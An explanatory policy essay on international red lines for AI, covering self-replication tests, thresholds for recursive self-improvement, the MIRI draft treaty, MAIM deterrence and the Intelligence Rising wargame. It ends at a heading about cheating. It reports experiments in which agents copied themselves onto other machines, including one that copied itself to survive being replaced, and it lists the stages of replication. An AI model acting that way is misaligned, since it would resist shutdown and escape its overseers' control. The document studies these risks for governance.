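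Defenders of open models also point out that open models trail the best closed ones, which gives others time to prepare. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cyber ability was six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which companies and governments can use advanced AI to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. If the gap stays the same, a downloadable model with Astra's September abilities could appear around March or April 2027. That leaves little time for hospitals and water companies to update their software, since some of them take years to replace old systems.

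Such a release could also weaken the safeguards on closed models. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A release in one country could thus lead a company in another to loosen its own rules. An international limit on these abilities would therefore have to cover developers who publish weights, and inspectors would have to check their models before publication, because the limit could not be enforced afterwards.

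## Limits on self-replication and self-improvement

An AI system that could copy itself onto other computers might spread without anyone deciding to release it. Published model weights cannot be recalled either, but the developer chooses whether to publish them. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote a single red line that forbids AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval and help. The two behaviours pose different problems for anyone drafting a rule, because an inspector can look for a copy, while self-improvement is a matter of degree and AI companies already use their models to build the next ones.

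### The danger of copies

People normally stop a faulty program by switching off the computer it runs on. This doesn't work if copies are running elsewhere, especially on machines whose owners don't know about them. Any other fault in the system would then be much harder to deal with, because the developer would first have to find every copy.

Copying an AI model is not harmful in itself. Online services start extra copies when demand rises and shut them down when it falls, mostly automatically. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses this routine job as a test, in which researchers ask an AI agent to spread work across servers and watch whether it replicates itself. A ban on self-replication therefore has to depend on permission. It should allow an agent to copy itself onto its operator's servers when instructed, but not onto a computer it has no permission to use.

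### Did AI cross the line in 2024?

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed this line, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested agents built on two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, by telling each agent to replicate itself and then leaving it alone. The Meta agent produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and the Alibaba agent in nine of ten, and neither ever refused. A copy counted even if it ran on the same machine as the original.

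In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then gave 32 systems ten trials each. Each system had to copy itself onto a simulated second device that the researchers provided. Eleven systems succeeded, some of them small enough to run on a personal computer. Larger models tended to do better. A model with 14 billion parameters (another word for weights) succeeded in 10 per cent of its trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70 per cent.

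The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the parts of self-replication separately. Its RepliBench tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60 per cent. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing.

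The different conclusions come largely from different definitions. The Fudan group defined replication as creating a separate, running copy, with the same functions, on a device the system can already access. This definition leaves out the first half of AISI's list. The models were all downloadable, so none had to steal its own weights, and the researchers supplied the computer. AISI included obtaining weights and computing power but tested the stages separately, so its scores don't show how often a model would complete the whole sequence. A model with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

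The results also conflict on installing the copy. This was one of the weaker stages in AISI's tests, but Fudan's best system managed it in most trials. The difference may be because the Fudan systems had their own files and a machine already available.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the 2025 Fudan study and RepliBench on whether they measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would hold outside the laboratory. The two received the same ratings but reached opposite conclusions, so the reviewers classed the evidence on replication as "speculative". More research might not settle the matter because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying system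 on the internet to see how far it spreads.

Whether the Fudan group's claim holds also depends on which red line is meant. The Beijing rule forbids even the ability to self-replicate, and by that test two popular models had crossed the line within nine months of the meeting. Stuart Russell has proposed forbidding attempts instead, whether or not they succeed, because an attempt indicates unacceptable intent. But in the main Fudan trials, a human had ordered the copying. Russell's rule fits a further trial from 2025 better, in which Pan and colleagues asked a system to keep itself running during an upgrade that would replace it. The system copied itself to another server without being explicitly told to. Even this case is ambiguous, because copying itself was a way to follow the instruction to keep running.

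### Replication results in 2026

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported agents that could do both, filling part of the gap left by the Fudan experiments. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) described tests at Anthropic of whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as Android TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

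Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at their past rate. They thought such a system would be hard to shut down but might spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double.

Critics replied that the tests did not show self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They objected that the experiments were simplified and that the model in control ran elsewhere. If the model did run elsewhere, the copies depended on a machine that someone could switch off, so they would not meet the Fudan group's definition, which requires a copy to survive without the original.

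A workable rule would probably forbid a system from copying itself onto any machine without permission from both the system's operator and the machine's owner. It would also require developers to test the whole sequence before release, including the stages that the Fudan group left out. Inspectors could also check a company's records for breaches if the model runs only on the company's own servers, but no such records exist for a downloadable model.

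### AI that builds its successor

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic said that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. The main fear is that each generation of models could build the next one faster, leaving developers and regulators less and less time to discover what was wrong with it. Senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warned in a joint statement that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to understand or control the results. The statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

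In December 2025, OpenAI said self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

However, the process has no obvious starting point. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and that the company's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. A ban on AI helping to build AI would therefore prohibit routine work at a leading laboratory. If the ban covered only AI building AI with no human involvement, it might not apply until very late, because a company could keep one person in the process to approve the results.

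### What could an inspector measure?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is a project to find usable thresholds. It starts from the view that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, and all the obvious candidates have gaps.

A rule could limit the share of research that AI does without people. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI does its part almost instantly and people do theirs at the same speed as before. Then:

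maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work that people still do)

If people still do 20 per cent of the work, research can go at most five times as fast. The maximum rises to twenty times at 5 per cent and a hundred times at 1 per cent. Automating the last few per cent of the work therefore raises the maximum far more than automating the first 80 per cent. That last part is probably also the hardest to measure, because it includes decisions such as which experiment to run next.

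The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of research it does. Anthropic's engineers could be writing more code themselves than they used to, even on the company's two figures, because one-fifth of an eightfold output is 1.6 times the original. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and how much research spending goes on capital, such as computers, rather than staff. These measures would be harder to misread, but a company whose employees spent all day approving AI's decisions could look less automated than it was.

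The speed of progress is closer to what people fear. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a threshold based on speed, which a model reaches if it produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. But by the time the company had confirmed, for example, three months at that pace, it would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. It is also hard to separate AI's contribution to the speedup from that of extra chips and staff.

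Laboratory tests give an earlier signal. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test does not measure how well a model chooses what to research. Anthropic tests that separately by showing a model the record of a work session up to the point where a researcher took a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher was wrong, this result does not mean that the model has better judgement overall.

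A ban on models changing their own weights seems the easiest to check, since inspectors could look for the change in training records, but it would not cover other kinds of self-improvement. An AI system could design a better model and train it from scratch, or improve the chips or software that a model uses, without changing its own weights. A ban broad enough to cover these cases would also forbid ordinary practice, because developers already train models on text that other models have written or graded.

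*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that a company may continue only while the people responsible can show that they understand what they are building. It notes that Anthropic has published measures of its staff's productivity and its ability to oversee AI agents, but has not proposed thresholds for these measures that would trigger limits. Understanding is closer to the real concern than any count of code. However, someone would still have to design the test, and a manager might pass by memorising an explanation that an AI system had written.

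### What 25 AI researchers thought

Specialists disagree about whether to set a red line. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including the one who described a red line as a dumb but trustworthy supervisor. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and which rules might help. Field identified the main themes in the transcripts, and the team used Claude to sort participants by their positions on several questions.

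Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make every other danger arrive sooner. They were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them. Almost all favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits.

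Participants named three main difficulties:

- **Precision:** the more exactly a rule defines the threshold, the further it moves from the danger it stands for.
- **Enforcement:** one company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
- **Timing:** a limit that comes too early holds back useful work, and one that comes too late is useless.

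The split cannot be generalised to the profession, because Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random and only 14 per cent of the 182 people they invited took part. The study also used "red line" to mean a trigger, so participants were judging a warning signal as much as a ban. Background mattered too, as company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research while academics more often saw major obstacles. People who doubt that the danger is coming will presumably notice the drawbacks of a limit more than its benefits.

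Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release AI systems that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If a rule applies only when a company releases a model, inspectors might therefore never see the most important models.

### Does a precise line miss the danger?

The replication experiments support the researchers' worry about precision. "A running copy on a device the system can access" is a clear definition, and eleven systems met it in a laboratory, but none became hard to shut down as a result. A threshold for self-improvement could go wrong in the same way. If governments set a maximum score on a coding test, a developer could train a model to stay just below it, or automate a part of research that the test doesn't cover.

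A treaty could combine a measured threshold with a general duty to keep AI research under human control, as British drink-driving law combines two offences. One is driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the body, and the other is driving while unfit through drink. Some people drive dangerously below the limit, but the police can test for it at the roadside, and the second offence covers drivers who are unfit but under the limit.

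The comparison is imperfect because alcohol affects drivers much as it always has, while methods of AI research change every year. Independent experts would have to revise the number regularly, and it would be better to use several measures because a developer would find it harder to manipulate them all at once. The objection therefore holds against a single permanent score but is much weaker against a set of measures that is regularly reviewed. However, companies and governments would find it harder to know in advance what such a rule forbids.

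### Too early or too late

One interview participant thought that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and the history of replication gives this view some support. Almost two years after the Fudan group announced that AI had crossed the red line for self-replication, Anthropic's researchers still described small models spreading on their own as a possibility some months away. A government that had banned every model able to replicate itself in 2024 would have banned several popular ones long before the danger arrived. Anthropic also later judged its own early threshold for replication too low.

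There is also good evidence for the opposite worry, that models will pass a limit before a treaty is agreed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions, rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026. A limit of 50 per cent would have seemed remote to negotiators starting work in October 2024, but models had passed it by February 2026. The length of task that AI agents complete about half the time has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, models would reach a limit set at eight times the current length in about a year, and treaties usually take longer than that.

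The best reply is to attach different responses to different thresholds. A low threshold could require only a report to the government, a higher one could bring in outside inspectors, and the highest could stop the work. If the first threshold turns out to be too early, the company loses little more than the time spent writing a report. Those who prefer transparency would get it at the first threshold, and governments would have better information when they set the last.

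Uuk and colleagues add that weak evidence does not justify inaction, because loss of control could be irreversible while the evidence can improve. Governments can lift a limit that proves unnecessary, but they may be unable to repair the damage if they impose one too late. This argument is strong for less demanding measures such as reporting, but weaker for a complete stop, which could delay medical research and give an advantage to any country that ignored the rule.

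Officials could rehearse the staged version in a simulation where they receive a series of reports showing AI doing more and more of a company's research. The exercise might show that they wait well past the threshold they chose beforehand. It could not test whether that threshold was a good choice, because the designers would have to invent the point at which the danger begins.

### The September 2026 statement

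On 24 September 2026, three days after the leaders of Norway, Finland and other countries called for control of frontier AI, three organisations published a response. They were CeSIA and The Future Society, which run the Global Call, and AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI governance. Their response, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. The three organisations want governments to turn these limits into a common, independently verified threshold.

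They also want an independent authority that can require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. This would cover the hidden models that many of the interviewed researchers expected. Auditors, rather than companies, would decide what to test and could publish their findings. Companies would have to report serious incidents quickly, and governments would prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down.

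By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, but no government or frontier AI company was among them.

The proposal gives a better answer to who should measure self-improvement than to what they should measure. It does not define safe self-improvement or set a numerical limit, and the companies' own limits are an uneven starting point. OpenAI has a threshold based on the speed of progress, while Anthropic has published measures of automation without trigger values. The phrase "until it can be done safely" avoids choosing a date, but the authority would still have to decide what counts as proof of safety. Developers and their critics would probably disagree about that as much as they now disagree about thresholds.

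The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signed the statement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), also called for pressure on the companies to limit their use of self-improvement immediately. A company could do this without waiting for a treaty, but it would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

AI Safety Connect and its partners want governments to start negotiating now on both the thresholds and the authority that would verify them. Governments may find it easier to agree on the authority first. It could start collecting reports and sending auditors into companies while governments were still negotiating the thresholds.

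## A ban on superintelligence, enforced by treaty or by threat

Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence rather than wait for governments to negotiate thresholds for self-improvement. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, and until the public strongly supports it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, September 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

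A ban on superintelligence must take effect before anyone builds one, so it has to restrict the work that leads up to it. Researchers have proposed two detailed ways to do this. One is a treaty under which inspectors monitor the computers that train AI. In the other, rival states would sabotage each other's most dangerous projects without needing a treaty.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

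The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would keep registers of chips, send inspectors and adjust the limits. Other states could join, and non-members would need special permission to buy AI chips from members. This arrangement deals with the objection that red lines bind the wrong states, but it gives two governments much control over everyone else's AI.

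The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
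| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

The draft's upper limit on training is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed the limit by mid-2025.

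To stop developers from training models in secret, the draft also covers chips. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s at a registered and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

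The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

A member accused of cheating must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then order extra monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a serious breach may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment involved, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. A member can leave the treaty with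 a year's notice, but must first hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

### Why the draft counts operations

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards would come too late. The draft therefore limits the number of operations used in training. A developer can estimate this number in advance, and an inspector can check whether the available chips could have performed more. The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar substitute in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder development of larger warheads.

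Computing power becomes a worse measure of a model's ability as training methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without asking permission. This is the main reason for the restrictions on research. Without them, the technical body would have to keep lowering the limits until they applied to home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such limits wrong and perhaps impossible to police.

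The draft is weaker on existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running them would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement now looks less sound, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by June 2026. If today's models can speed up AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which would be harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

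### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if both had the resources to cheat. It concluded that verification was probably feasible for many agreements, even in the near term, although most of the methods it studied needed years of development. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

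| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Usable at once, given access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Hidden projects and banned research | Usable at once |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can run finished models but not train large new ones efficiently | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
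| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is doing the declared work, without revealing the owner's data | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Chips that report their own location | Nobody has moved them | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | The operator's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

Inspectors can often make up for missing technology if a government lets them into the building. Until secure chips are ready, the treaty would keep inspectors on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on secure chips and expected them to take another two to five years.

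Small sites are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. By their figures for chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the banned level of training in about 12 days. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers to reveal hidden sites and offers them and their families asylum. Whistleblowers might expose a project with hundreds of staff, but one run by a handful of loyal engineers would be much harder to catch.

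The treaty also allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites in each country every year. This is a high number by historical standards. Early in 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the arms control of that period.

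Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its own council vote to stop it. A revised draft should probably copy that rule.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

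*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. They consider a moratorium without verification ineffective. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it, because it could not trust the rival's promises about how the AI would be used. A rival that expected sabotage might not start the project.

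They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a situation that may soon exist anyway and say they are not advocating attacks. They want governments to make it more stable with an escalation ladder, which runs roughly as follows:

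1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. The state openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. It attacks the data centres physically.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step on the escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to back down and shows how seriously the attacker takes the matter. The ladder works better if the lower steps remain effective, so supporters of MAIM advise against hardening data centres in ways that would leave missiles as the only option. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths in an attack.

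In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely states are to behave this way, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that MAIM can seem plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall.

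### Which act would trigger an attack?

Critics object that nobody knows what a state would have to do to provoke sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence to work, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to get the forbidden result without crossing the line, the other side must be able to see when it is crossed, and both must know where it is. Hendrycks's main candidate for the line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. But companies automate research gradually, and even inspectors with full access have only poor measures of self-improvement. A state could advance in steps that each looked too small to justify an attack.

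An unclear line can start a conflict if a nervous government attacks a project that was never dangerous, or if a government unknowingly crosses the line and sees the response as unprovoked aggression. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who is unaware of it.

Events in 2026 give some support to the critics. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that one red line could be training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability, and *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack as a critical capability. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber. No state is publicly known to have attacked the company in response. Rivals may never have considered this a red line, or they may have considered it one but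 thought an attack too risky, and a developer trying not to cross a red line could not tell which.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, because it would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence and rivals would have time to act. The paper also denies that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also work without a precise threshold. Governments could keep talking where doubt remained, and the first mild acts of sabotage would show that a line had been crossed.

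The power grid example shows that a threat can work when the *response* is uncertain. It is weaker evidence that a threat can work when the *act* is uncertain, since everyone would notice a national blackout. American policy on Taiwan is similar, because the United States does not say whether it would fight, but an invasion would be obvious. A company automates research inside its own offices, and even its managers may disagree about how far the automation has gone. The objection is therefore strong against a red line on automated research, though not against ambiguity in general.

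Supporters also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state first needs good information to make a believable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with espionage and develop into verification. American and Soviet arms control followed that sequence. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites and similar means, and regular inspections of missile sites began only with the 1987 treaty. But satellites, which could count missile silos, cannot show what software a data centre is running.

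### A deterrence calculation

All the payoffs in this example are invented. A state that crosses the red line gains 10 if nobody answers and loses 30 if a rival answers with an attack. A state that holds back gets 0. If *p* is the chance of an answer, the average payoff from crossing is:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* = 10 − 40*p*

This is negative when *p* is above 25 per cent, so a state that cares only about its average payoff will then hold back.

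Now suppose that rivals also make mistakes and attack restrained states 20 per cent of the time. Holding back is no longer worth 0, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 30 is worth −6 on average. Crossing is deterred only if:

10 − 40*p* < −6

The chance of an answer must now exceed 40 per cent. A state that may be attacked anyway has less reason to behave.

Verification therefore helps deterrence by making rivals more likely to notice a real crossing and less likely to attack a state that has shown restraint. Attacking at the first suspicion is a poor substitute because it makes wrongful attacks more likely as well as responses to real crossings. If rivals attacked restrained states 60 per cent of the time, they would have to respond to more than 70 per cent of real crossings to deter them. A vague line can still deter in this model, provided it does not cause too many mistakes. Rivals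 who respond to half of all crossings succeed if they wrongly attack a fifth of restrained states. They fail if they wrongly attack two-fifths, because they would then need to respond to more than 55 per cent of crossings.

This favours a line that outsiders can see. MIRI's essay recommends moving the line back from automated research to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The two approaches then become quite similar. Under the draft treaty, sabotage is the last resort, and Hendrycks and Khoja want the more stable forms of MAIM to include verification. The drawback of the earlier line is that it forbids a lot of work that would have turned out to be harmless.

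The model leaves out several things that could change the result. If a government believed that superintelligence would bring permanent dominance and valued it at 100 instead of 10, the required chance of an answer would rise from 25 to 77 per cent, even without mistakes. An attack might also do a state less harm than the model assumes. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If a state lost only 2 from a failed attempt, rivals would have to answer more than 83 per cent of crossings. Sabotage may not even destroy the programme. The Stuxnet worm probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay, and sabotage in tabletop exercises has tended to slow AI projects without stopping them.

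Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a determined rival, who must spend money on protection instead of research. The model also assumes that restraint is safe, but a state that holds back may fear that its rival will not. It leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of its own AI, a risk that would make crossing the line less attractive to a government that took it seriously. It also assumes that the rival is willing to attack, although an attack could start a war.

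A wargame could help estimate the chances but not the payoffs. Its organisers could give teams ambiguous intelligence about each other's data centres, vary the amount of inspection, and count how often a team attacked another that had kept the rules. But they would have to assume how much a real government would value superintelligence.

### The case against any such ban

The first drawback of the draft treaty is that it would postpone, possibly for decades, whatever better general-purpose models might contribute to medicine or science. Its exemptions are better suited to a program that only reads X-rays than to a general assistant that helps a laboratory design experiments, write code and interpret the results. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think the alternative could be human extinction. They reject a short pause because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence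 safe.

Enforcement has its own dangers. Governments would monitor researchers' jobs, interview them about their work and place auditors in some organisations. A ban on teaching and publishing certain ideas would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a serious reply, but it depends on superintelligence being achievable fairly soon. If it is not, researchers would be under surveillance for no benefit.

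Threats of force are also least believable against the states it is most important to deter. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. China and the United States already have such weapons, and either could retaliate for an attack on its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* reasonably argues that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of war, so threatening force and allowing a race are both dangerous. Deterrence might gain time for safety research, though probably not indefinitely, because better chips and methods would make secret projects easier.

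Many people doubt that the danger is near, or that it exists. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task, so most apparently thought the chance was lower. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. This matters a great deal because a treaty would need China's signature, and enforcement by threat would depend on China believing in the danger.

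Some strategists reject both the treaty and the threat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should become resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be decisive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If a country could survive coming second, it would have less reason to race or to attack the leader. Scher and colleagues answer that some AI-enabled weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against.

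Recent progress is evidence against the view that very capable AI is far away. It is weaker evidence about whether such AI would be catastrophic, since a system's abilities do not show what it would do with them. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction is unacceptable. That is a good reason to act, but to justify this ban, a government would also have to estimate how much of that risk the ban would remove and how much risk of war it would add.

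Delaney recommends research on verification to people on both sides of the dispute about MAIM, because it would give governments the option of enforcing a limit later. The same reasoning should appeal to a government that doubts the danger, because secure chips and trusted data centres take years to develop. If the government waited until it was convinced, it would have to rely on cameras, interviews and spies.

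## Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which players run the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies as they race to build very advanced AI. The game grew out of a role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017, and since 2024 it has belonged to a British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay. It is mainly a teaching tool, but it also provides some evidence about how people behave once a red line exists, because teams sometimes agree to limit AI and then secretly break the agreement.

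### How the game works

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe the earliest games, in which players chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything. The facilitator, who runs the game, decided what happened as a result. Such games were hard to compare, so the designers fixed the roles and added rules in 2019. The online version that followed in 2020 has four teams, usually of two or three people. Each turn covers two years and goes roughly like this:

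1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything from passing a law to blockading an island. Because there are only two, a government that spends one on inspections has to neglect something else.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which inventions have to come before others.
4. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep both policy actions and research secret.
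5. The facilitator works out the results of all the choices together, often with dice, and describes the new state of the world.

The technology tree has two branches, one for AI that understands language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in complex environments. The fourth and last level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Some inventions along the way cause problems, such as unemployment, that players can try to reduce.

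Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft (influence), hard (military) and cyber (hacking). The facilitator tracks global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. A team that reaches the last level must roll dice to find out whether its AI is safe, which gives teams a reason to research safety beforehand.

### A team considers cheating

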